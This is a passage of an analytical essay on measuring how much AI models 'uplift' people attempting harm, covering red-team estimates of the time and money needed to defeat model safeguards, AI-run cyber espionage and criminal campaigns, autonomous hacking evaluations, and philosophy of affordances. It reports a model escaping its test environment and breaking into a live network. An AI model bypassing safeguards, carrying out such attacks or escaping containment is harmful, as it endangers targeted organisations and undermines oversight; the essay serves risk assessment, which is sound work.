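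Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that experts needed about five hours to get past safeguards on biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Cyber safeguards have since become harder to defeat, at least at some companies. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to get past those on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated them, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

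Money can replace some of the time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated the cost of defeating each one's safeguards with its tools. For two models, the cost was less than $300 each. FAR.AI found no general workaround for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. A novice with the safety case's maximum budget of $30,000 could easily afford to defeat either of the first two, but a workaround for one of the others would take nearly half the budget or more. These figures describe a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise in defeating safeguards increased the number of successful methods about tenfold, which is direct evidence that this skill changes what a user can get.

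In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber safeguard tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 59% seems low, given that the model resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI probably counted only the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI also had to get past the filters around it. Neither percentage can be converted into hours, so neither is enough for the uplift model.

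A user can also get past a refusal without gaining uplift. In 2026, a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. If that is right, the researcher bypassed a safeguard but gained nothing over the baseline.

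### When one person's workaround serves everyone

In Clymer and colleagues' formula, attempts are independent, but people can share what they find. If somebody in the invented example publishes a method that removes the whole delay, the proportion who finish rises from 49.7% to 67.0% in the more persistent population. It more than triples, from 6.1% to 20.2%, in the less persistent one, which the safeguards had deterred more. The typical attacker's skill then hardly matters, because only one person has to find the method. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

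Clymer and colleagues address this by relying on a fast response from the developer, who keeps testing after release, watches for published workarounds, and promises to fix or restrict the model within a month. In a simulation with example inputs, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold after safeguards failed completely, because attempts take a long time to finish. They acknowledge that the argument fails for harms that need only a few answers. The argument also assumes that news of a workaround does not encourage more people to try.

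A task that falls from 200 hours to 80 will probably attract people who would never have started it, so the safety case's assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed is doubtful and leaves out part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* accounts for the extra attempts with a measure called volume uplift, which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI.

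### Bans and safeguards that depend on the user

The uplift model counts an account ban as lost hours. This fits someone who only has to open another account, but a ban may come with a report to the police, which extra hours can't offset. Fear of being identified could deter people who would have spent another hundred hours. Losing access may also make people give up sooner, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But bans have little effect on users who can reach a model another way, such as the scientists who used Claude through resellers.

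Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, suggested that companies check users' identities and limit access for those most likely to cause harm. Companies now do some of this. OpenAI says in its safety overview that it has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behavior for users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic writes that legitimate security testing differs from an attack in who does the work and with what authorization. It expects to block requests for this kind of work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

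Under such a system, two people who type the same words may face different safeguards, so the delay E depends partly on how a company classifies the user. A trained professional with a respectable employer might face the shortest delay, which would be a problem if that person meant harm.

### Models without effective safeguards

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, are much harder to protect. Users can cheaply remove the refusals, and the developer cannot repair a copy that somebody else is running. Davies estimated that these models' safeguards were about 15 times easier to defeat.

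Suppose an open-weight model with no working safeguards would let people finish the invented task in 120 hours. Nobody would then spend 140 hours on the protected model. The protected model adds nothing to what people can already do, so its safeguards appear to remove 100% of its uplift. Yet 9.1% of the less persistent population and 54.9% of the more persistent one would finish using the open model, more than would have finished with only the protected model available. The protected model's developer could report perfect safeguards even though the overall risk from AI had increased.

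Safeguards that skilled users can remove may still be worth adding to an open-weight model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of such releases, distinguishes sophisticated misusers, who remove the safeguards, from opportunistic ones, some of whom give up. In that analysis, safeguards are worthwhile if the opportunistic misuse they prevent outweighs the inconvenience to people using the model for defense and any other benefits lost. Whether they are worthwhile therefore depends on how much of the threat comes from people who give up easily.

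Safeguards on the leading models can also delay uplift. In the invented example, they keep the task at 120 hours instead of 80 until an open-weight model matches the protected one in capability. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

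## Cyberattacks in which the AI does most of the work

When a model only gives advice, the result depends heavily on what the user asks, believes and can carry out. But an AI agent that does the whole task may need little more than an instruction to begin. If anyone can give that instruction, uplift might seem to depend on the model alone. Cyberattacks are a good test of this idea because attackers have already handed much of the work to AI.

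Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, at times performing several operations per second.

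People chose the targets and built the software that divided the work among copies of Claude. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work, so the person supplied between 1% and 14% of the working time. Claude's share of the tactical work doesn't account for the people who built the system, which probably took more skill than approving Claude's requests.

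Claude also made mistakes that the attackers had to catch. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic regards these mistakes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, partly because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical evidence that outsiders could check. Others compared Claude's role with that of the automated tools hackers had used for decades. The share of the work done by AI also doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the group would have achieved without AI. A well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of the same organizations using its own staff. AI may have helped mainly by letting it attack more of them at once.

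### Attackers with fewer resources

Anthropic predicted in 2025 that less experienced groups would soon be able to run similar attacks. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic writes that this way of working has spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organizations, many connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole data from companies and demanded money for it. In one of their operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. The people directing the attacks often did not understand the networks they were attacking.

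Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about who is behind an attack from its sophistication. The news site CyberScoop summarized the finding as AI having removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The report is easier to check than the 2025 one because it lists some of the attackers' software and internet addresses, and because Microsoft had separately described one group's methods.

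It is less clear how unskilled these attackers were. Anthropic did not measure what they could do without AI, and it picked the cases because they were unusual. The activist may have been a capable programmer. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates studying computing, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive security.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a similar change from the victims' side. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks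 largely to widely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. It also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability.

This fits Anthropic's account better than it first appears, because AI can let one person do the work of a team without giving that person any method the team lacked. In that case, the uplift is mostly in speed, scale and cost.

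### Skill among banned users

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the best data on attackers' skill. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account has a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Attackers' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and so accounted for about 8% of the variation. ITPro reported that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

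Guru and colleagues conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets. Their data do not support this well, because the score measures how worrying a case is, not how much AI improved the attacker's results. If AI lets skilled and unskilled people carry out equally serious attacks, the unskilled have gained more. The study also covers only people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it may miss unskilled users who achieved very little.

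The researchers found that the riskiest attackers stood out by how they organized the model's work. The state group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk attackers. It stood out because it had built software to make Claude carry out one stage after another. By 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download software that did much the same, including people who could not have built it themselves.

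### What models can do without a person

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, measures models by the length of task they can complete, using the time a human expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it calculated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold each year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, so the test could not measure its limit.

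The institute also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That network was small and undefended, and the model began with access to it.

A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from December 2026 in which both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network,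 and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Evading defenders may still be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports a 100% success rate for the model on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Human skill could therefore still matter against a well-defended organization.

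Models have also entered real systems. Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached computers outside the tests, mostly by basic means. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a more serious incident in July, in which a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network. These incidents are good evidence that a model can get into some real systems without a skilled operator guiding each step. They are weaker evidence of what a novice could do, because experts had set up the tests and given the models their tools and goals.

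Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, argues that the unit of cyber risk is increasingly the model together with its surrounding software, tools and autonomy, a list that leaves out the user.

### Why the baseline still matters

Suppose that an AI agent succeeds in 60% of attacks, no matter who starts it, and that users let it do the work. (Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.) Without AI, the newcomers, trained people and specialists succeed at the same rates as in the first invented example.

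| | Without AI | With the AI in charge | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 1% | 60% | +59 | 60 |
| Trained people | 20% | 60% | +40 | 3.0 |
| Specialists | 70% | 60% | −10 | 0.86 |

The result with AI is the same for everyone, but the uplift ranges from a large gain to a loss. If A is the AI's success rate and b is the user's own, the average uplift is

A − b.

The user's skill now affects only the success rate without the AI. This would remain true with a better AI. If the AI succeeded every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, the three groups would gain 99, 80 and 30 points. No group would do worse with the AI than without it, but newcomers would still gain 69 points more than specialists.

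Greater autonomy can even make uplift depend more on the user. Suppose that users hand over only a share d of their attempts and do the rest alone. Their average uplift is then

d·(A − b),

the same formula that described support agents who accepted some of an AI's suggestions. With an A of 60% and half of the attempts handed over, newcomers gain 29.5 points and specialists lose 5, a gap of 34.5. When they hand over everything, the gap doubles to 69.

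Specialists do not have to hand over the task, of course. They could attempt the attack themselves and use the AI only if they fail. If the two attempts are independent and the first does not alert the defenders, the specialists' success rate rises to

1 − (0.3 × 0.4) = 88%,

a gain of 18 points. Trained people who did the same would reach 68%, while newcomers would barely exceed 60%. Skill would then affect the result with AI again, as well as the baseline.

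Autonomy probably removes one source of variation. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices generally scored below the models they were using, partly because they asked poor questions or rejected right answers. An agent that carries out the task itself gives novices fewer opportunities to do either.

Uplift would be the same for everyone if all users had the same baseline. It is also nearly the same when AI achieves far more than any individual could. Suppose that three people working alone could break into zero, one and three organizations in a month, and that an AI-run operation would break into 14 for any of them. They would gain 14, 13 and 11 break-ins, so for many purposes it would be reasonable to say that the model adds about a dozen. Because agents can attack many targets at once, uplift in the number of targets comes nearest to being a property of the model alone. Even then,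 the second person would break into 14 times as many organizations as they would alone, and the third less than five times as many.

### A risk model with five levels of attacker

If AI-run attacks bring everyone to a similar result, uplift should fall as attackers' skill rises. The 2025 study *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no strong correlation between the two. Its researchers ranked attackers from OC1, which stands for amateurs, to OC5, the most capable state institutions. They then modeled nine types of attack, each carried out by attackers of a particular level. For each type, they calculated

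yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They estimated the four quantities without AI and again with the best AI of late 2025, using its scores on two tests of hacking ability. AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. It decreased the expected damage from espionage by the most capable states and from ransomware attacks on large companies.

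These results are based on expert judgment and simulation. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one type of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values. When the researchers compared the two methods on the same type of attack, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

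The two decreases are particularly doubtful. The simulated experts thought AI would hinder capable attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates had, and this lowered the averages by itself.

A more basic weakness in the comparison between levels is that the study never estimated uplift for all five on the same attack. An amateur sending fraudulent emails and a state agency stealing secrets differ in their methods and targets as well as their skill. With only nine cases, a correlation also has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

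The study also modeled AI that was much less autonomous than the models of late 2026. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts assumed that the AI of the time could not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their finding is still a reason not to assume that amateurs always gain more than experts, or the reverse.

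### What the person still supplies

Anthropic found that attackers kept control of what mattered most to them, including choosing targets, making money from stolen data and reviewing results. It also found that more autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, since a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals. Two users whose agents succeed equally often may therefore do very different amounts of damage if only one of them knows which network is worth attacking.

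Access to a capable model also varies. None of the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest model families. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. If newcomers in the example had only a one-in-five chance of getting an unrestricted agent and otherwise worked alone, their success rate would be about 13% instead of 60%.

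Money for computing is less of an obstacle. The fastest run cost $50, and at that price a hundred attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost $5,000. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen accounts. Criminals still have to turn a break-in into income. One Russian-speaking attacker hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for a victim's data, but finding a buyer or extracting a ransom requires contacts and experience that have little to do with hacking.

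Judging the AI's results may soon need less human skill. The attackers in the 2025 campaign had to check Claude's discoveries themselves, but by 2026 Anthropic had seen the activist use agents to check the findings of different AI models. Some checks are already easy, such as testing whether a stolen password works. It is harder to tell whether an AI has picked out the important documents from a large collection, and an experienced intelligence officer would presumably do this better than a novice.

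### Work that an agent cannot do by itself

Cyberattacks involve very little physical work, whereas in a laboratory someone has to handle the materials. An agent that has planned a step in a cyberattack can usually carry it out on the same computer, see whether it worked and try again.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with a harmless biological system. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, received the results and proposed further changes, working from fixed instructions without scientific guidance from people. The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original. Unlike in cyberattacks where the AI does most of the work, human scientists had to carry out every round.

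A cyber agent can supply both the plan and the practical skill, q and b in the earlier formula q × b, while a model that only plans laboratory work leaves b to the user. Suppose the laboratory model produces a sound plan 60% of the time for everyone. A novice with a 1% chance of carrying out a sound plan then succeeds 0.6% of the time, and an expert with a 40% chance succeeds 24% of the time. The success rate with AI therefore still depends on the user, as the baseline does. This agrees with the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, in which more than half of the AI users who had a workable plan for assembling DNA still failed.

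Robots could narrow this difference. OpenAI and its partners tested one that carried out laboratory work from written instructions. One of GPT-5's early changes improved the robot's results 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold improvement human scientists got. However, the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies containing the DNA as the scientists did. A novice would also need access to such a robot, and its owner might ask what the work was for.

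## Stairs and keys: properties a thing has only in relation to a user

Even an AI agent that succeeds equally often for everyone gives more uplift to some users than to others. Many ordinary objects also have properties that depend on the user, and psychologists and philosophers have studied them for decades. For example, whether a step is climbable depends on the person climbing it.

In 1984, the psychologist William Warren asked tall and short adults to judge which steps they could climb without using their hands. The tall group accepted higher steps, but in both groups the highest step judged climbable was about 0.88 times the group's leg length. By that ratio, someone with legs 75 cm long can climb a step of up to 66 cm, and someone with legs 95 cm long can manage about 84 cm. A 75 cm step is therefore climbable for the second person but not for the first.

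Leg length alone does not always predict which steps a person can climb. Later researchers found that the ratio of step height to leg length did not work for older adults, whose weaker legs also limited them. In another experiment, which used projected images of steps, tall and short people gave similar judgments. A single trait can describe one group of users well and another badly, and researchers run the same risk when they describe AI users only by their scientific training.

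The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Warren's study as the first published experimental work on affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action that an environment offers an animal. An apple affords eating to most people, even when they are not hungry, but not to cats. An affordance therefore depends on what users can do, but not on what they currently want. Uplift trials rely on the same distinction when they use volunteers with no harmful intentions to estimate how much a model would help someone who had them.

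Gibson also thought that people perceive affordances directly, without working them out. This part of his theory does not carry over to AI. People can see roughly how high a step is, but the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

Researchers also have to decide when an action counts as possible. Franchak and Adolph (2014) warn that studies define this very differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Some researchers use the highest step a person can ever climb, which that person might manage only once in ten attempts. Similarly, the claim that a novice "can" complete a harmful task with a model could mean that one novice in a hundred succeeds or that most do.

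### Whether an affordance belongs to the object

Michael Turvey and colleagues argued in 1981 that an affordance is a property of the object, specifically a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "power", "capacity" and "capability" among the other words for a disposition. A glass is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it, even if nobody ever does. On this view, a stair is likewise climbable when nobody is near it, and climbing happens when an animal with a matching disposition, the ability to climb, reaches the stair.

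Dispositions often come in pairs like this. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with emphasizing that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other, and that they then produce the response jointly. When salt dissolves in water, for instance, both contribute.

Anthony Chemero disagreed with Turvey. In Koutamanis's (2025) summary, he held that an affordance is a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its environment, not a property of either. One reason he gave is that abilities do not behave like dispositions. Salt always dissolves under the right conditions, but a good climber sometimes trips on an ordinary stair. Stoffregen (2003), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, also rejects Turvey's definition, but treats affordances as properties of the animal and its environment together.

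Chemero's point about abilities fits AI use well, since a skilled person with a good model still fails some of the time. But the dispute makes little difference to how anyone should report uplift. If Turvey is right, a step can have the property of being climbable by adults without being climbable by toddlers. Someone who prefers his view can call uplift a property of the model, as long as they say for whom.

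### When the lock changes

Many philosophers have held that dispositions are intrinsic, which means that two perfect copies of an object must have the same ones. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some are extrinsic. A key has the power to open a particular door, but it loses that power if the owner changes the lock, even though the key is unaltered. Weight is another of her examples, because an object weighs less on the moon than on Earth even though the object itself is the same.

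Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, rejects her definition and proposes a simpler one. He argues that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Park says that Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar also held that all dispositions are intrinsic. The argument is persuasive for fragility, since a glass alone in the universe would presumably still be fragile. It is less persuasive for the key. A lone key would still have the right shape for a certain kind of lock, but it seems odd to say it could open a front door that does not exist.

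Both sides can agree that, after the owner changes the lock, the key can still open locks of the old shape but can no longer open this door. They disagree about which of these descriptions picks out a genuine disposition. A model can be described in the same two ways. One description is that it would raise the success rate of people with a given skill and set of tools by 20 percentage points, which remains true whether or not any such people exist. The other is that it gives 20 points of uplift to the people who might attempt a particular harm this year, which can stop being true even if the model stays the same.

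Uplift also depends on whether people have another way to do the task, which has no equivalent in McKitrick's example. If the lock stays the same but somebody leaves the back door open, the key still opens the front door but no longer helps anyone get into the house. Uplift can likewise disappear even if the model works as well as ever.

Suppose a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) never change. At first, 20% of a group succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The following table shows two ways that figure could change.

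| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Users learn to ask better questions | 20% | 55% | 35 |
| A better free tool appears instead | 35% | 40% | 5 |

The figures are invented, but both kinds of change happen, so an uplift result can go out of date even when the developer has not changed the model.

The opposite view of dispositions leads to much the same conclusion. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) proposes definitions for databases that record what people, machines and organizations can do. It classes capabilities as dispositions, and holds that nothing can gain or lose a disposition without a physical change. Salt can stop being soluble only if its structure changes. A lecturer can get tenure without changing physically, when someone signs a document. The paper calls tenure a role because it depends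 on outside circumstances.

By this test, uplift cannot be a capability of the model, because it can change while the weights stay the same. What a user can do with the model might still be a capability of the two together. Beverley and colleagues allow groups to have capabilities that no member has alone. For example, two soldiers can attack aircraft together if one can operate targeting equipment and the other can fire missiles. But uplift is not quite a capability of the pair either, because a better search engine can reduce the difference the model makes without changing the user or the model.

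### What it means for a model to have a capability

If uplift is not a capability of the model, we need another account of what developers measure when they test a model alone. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed one. They start from the fact that a model can fail at a task it is able to do, perhaps because somebody worded the question badly, and can succeed at a task it is not able to do, for example by repeating a memorized answer.

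They therefore suggest that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying" to do that task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, and does not imply that the model has intentions.

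Harding and Sharadin offer a test for this, using addition as an example. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would get the original question right but fail the test, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

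This account explains why safeguards can reduce harm without removing a capability. Training a model to refuse makes it try less often, but it may still succeed when it does try. A filter that blocks every harmful answer leaves the model's general ability in place, but people using the filtered product cannot benefit from it. Harding and Sharadin compare the effect to masking, the philosophical term for when something prevents a disposition from showing, as bubble wrap keeps a fragile vase from breaking.

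Harding and Sharadin say much less about tasks that need a human partner. They point out that "this model can create malware" and "inexperienced programmers can create malware using this model" are different claims, and that the second could be true even if the first is false. They leave the connection between the two claims for other work.

We could extend the account by treating the user as a background condition, like the prompt, but we would then need to test whether the model contributed to the result. Otherwise a model could count as able to do almost anything, since even a useless chatbot would be present when a sufficiently skilled biologist using it succeeded. We could adapt the test for addition by changing or removing the model's advice and checking whether the result changes. If the biologist succeeds anyway, the model does not explain the success. A comparison group in an uplift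 trial serves the same purpose.

The other option is to treat the ability as the user's. A person is then able to do a task with a model if they reliably succeed when they try it with the model's help. This makes sense of the claim about inexperienced programmers, but it still doesn't measure uplift, because an expert who would succeed just as often alone is also able to do the task with the model.

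Esvelt's experiment with mirror bacteria shows how much a model's capability can differ from the help its users get. Esvelt got a high score from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If his questions did not give the answer away, Harding and Sharadin's account would count that score as evidence that the model had the capability, because the account requires only one good way of questioning the model. Yet the biologists he tested got little from the same model, and Esvelt himself gained nothing because he already knew the answer.

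### The gun and its holder

So far, the user's aim has stayed fixed while their chance of achieving it changed. Philosophers of technology argue that tools can also change what people want to do. Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek developed the technological mediation approach, which holds that a tool helps shape how its user sees the world and acts in it. Ihde emphasized that the same tool can have different stable uses for different people, so no single use is built into it.

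A standard example, which Verbeek takes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, is a person holding a gun. Latour thought that a person with a gun can do things, and may come to want things, that neither the person nor the gun would bring about alone. Someone who only meant to frighten or injure an enemy may end up killing them. The gun is also different in that person's hand from what it was in a locked drawer. Latour therefore rejected both the slogan that guns kill people and the slogan that people kill people and guns are only tools.

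If AI has a similar effect, uplift trials would miss it, because the researchers choose the task. Suppose an activist plans to deface a company's website and uses an AI agent to get in. The agent also finds the company's customer records, and the activist decides to steal them. A trial that measured success at defacing websites would record some uplift, but not the theft, a more serious crime that the activist had not planned. A model could also reduce harm in this way, for instance by persuading someone to drop a plan.

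The theory of mediation gives no estimate of how often either thing happens, and it is easy to overstate. Many people who plan a serious attack have a fixed aim long before they choose their tools, and for them the usual measure of uplift may leave out very little. The theory is most useful for people who have vague aims or act on opportunities, and an uplift trial with a set task is least informative about these people.

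In *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning*, the sociologist Jenny Davis (2022) defines affordances as the ways a technology's features "shape, but do not determine" its uses and effects. She asks whether a technology requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. These categories describe safeguards better than a division into possible and impossible. A model that answers a dangerous question vaguely, for example, discourages the user without refusing.

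Some work on AI risk uses "affordances" in a different sense. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, uses the word for the tools and opportunities available to the AI system itself, such as internet access. Here the AI is the climber, and its surroundings are the stairs. This sense suits an agent that acts largely by itself, but it leaves out what the person who started the agent could have done without it.

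### Taking the best possible user

There is an obvious way to try to get the user out of the definition. A stair is climbable by somebody if the person with the longest and strongest legs can climb it. Similarly, we could define a model's uplift as the largest uplift that any user could get from it:

maximum uplift = the largest value of Y1(u) − Y0(u) over all users u.

The formula no longer mentions a particular user, so the result looks like a fact about the model alone. Such a figure also has a good practical use. Security engineers usually plan for the strongest attacker they might face, and a developer that cannot know who will use its model may reasonably do the same. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability takes a similar step, since it requires only one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds.

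This is the strongest argument against the relational claim, but the maximum still depends on which users it covers. If it covers every possible user, it is almost always close to 100 percentage points. One possible user has every practical skill, unlimited money and a perfect laboratory, but lacks a single fact and will certainly fail without it. Any source that supplies the fact takes this person from certain failure to nearly certain success. That source could be a current model, an outdated chatbot or a library book the person didn't already have. All three would get the same score, so a maximum over every possible user is no use for judging risk.

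To get a useful answer, we have to leave out users as unlikely as this one, and that means deciding who might realistically attempt the harm. In the earlier example of newcomers, trained people and specialists, the maximum depends on who is included and how we measure it:

| Users allowed | Largest gain in points | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers only | 3 | 4.0 |
| Specialists only | 7 | 1.1 |
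| All three groups | 20 (trained people) | 4.0 (newcomers) |

"Best possible user" is also ambiguous, because the people who do best with the model need not be the ones who gain most from it. Someone who recruits the most skilled people available, expecting them to gain the most, would measure an uplift of only 7 points, while trained people gain 20.

The maximum also depends on resources and baselines. A user with a laboratory may gain a lot from advice that is worthless to someone without one. If the baseline includes an equally good open-weight model, the maximum may be close to zero, and it can fall that low as soon as another company releases such a model.

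Someone defending the objection could answer by fixing all these choices in advance. They might specify a novice with a science degree, $30,000 and three months, who can use search engines but no AI. This is sensible, because every developer would then use the same test and their results could be compared. But the test would measure the model's uplift only for that kind of user. We could not infer from it how much a virologist would gain, just as we cannot infer how much fuel a car uses on a motorway from a figure for city driving.

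Another possible answer is to test the model alone. This measures a property of the model, its capability under the stated conditions, but not uplift. Even when a user hands over the whole task, uplift depends on how well that user would have done without the model.

### What belongs to the model

Although uplift depends on the user, some comparisons between models depend on the user much less. Suppose that the same people, with the same alternatives, could use either an old model or a new one. The difference in uplift is

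[Y1(new) − Y0] − [Y1(old) − Y0] = Y1(new) − Y1(old).

When we compare two models against the same baseline, the baseline cancels out. If the new model also gives every group of users better results than the old one, it has more uplift whatever the mix of users. We cannot say how much more without knowing the mix, because the difference may vary between groups. If the new model helps experts more but confuses beginners, even the ranking may depend on the mix.

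The model's own features can also explain why so many different people succeed with it. By Warren's ratio, anyone with legs longer than about 17 cm can climb a 15 cm step, which includes practically every healthy adult. If thousands of people climb a particular staircase every day, the low steps explain this better than the length of each person's legs. Similarly, participants in Anthropic's planning trials scored higher with Claude Opus 4 than with Claude Sonnet 4, most likely because of the model.

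A developer cannot excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that uplift also depends on users, because the developer can change the model but has little control over who tries to misuse it. One change to a widely used model can affect millions of pairings of user and model. A gun manufacturer is in a similar position, since a gun's design helps explain why it is deadly when so many different people use it.

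How much the model affects a user's success depends on the task. Anyone who can start a capable cyber agent may get nearly the same result from it, so success depends mostly on the agent. The model matters less in a laboratory, where someone with a workable plan can still fail to carry it out. Warren could predict who would climb a step from the ratio between one measurement of the step and one of the climber. Nobody has yet found a comparable rule for predicting uplift from measurements of a model and a user.

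## The notebook and the cockpit: whether a person and a model form one performer

Uplift depends on both the user and the model, but it does not follow that the two form a single thing that performs the task. A debt depends on both a borrower and a lender, but the two do not form a single thing that owes money. Similarly, uplift could depend on both the user and the model even if the user performed the whole task and the model was only a tool.

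It is easy to accept a weak version of the further claim, that a person and a model can have a joint capability without sharing a mind. The two soldiers who can attack aircraft only as a pair have such a capability. Beverley and colleagues add that new capabilities can come from how a group's members are arranged, which may be why the same person and model do better with some interfaces than with others.

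The stronger version is that the model becomes part of the user's thinking, or that the person, the model and their surroundings think as one system. Researchers were debating this long before modern chatbots, using notebooks and aircraft instruments as examples.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would call that thinking, so Clark and Chalmers argue that rotating it with the button should count too. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call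 it thinking had it happened inside.

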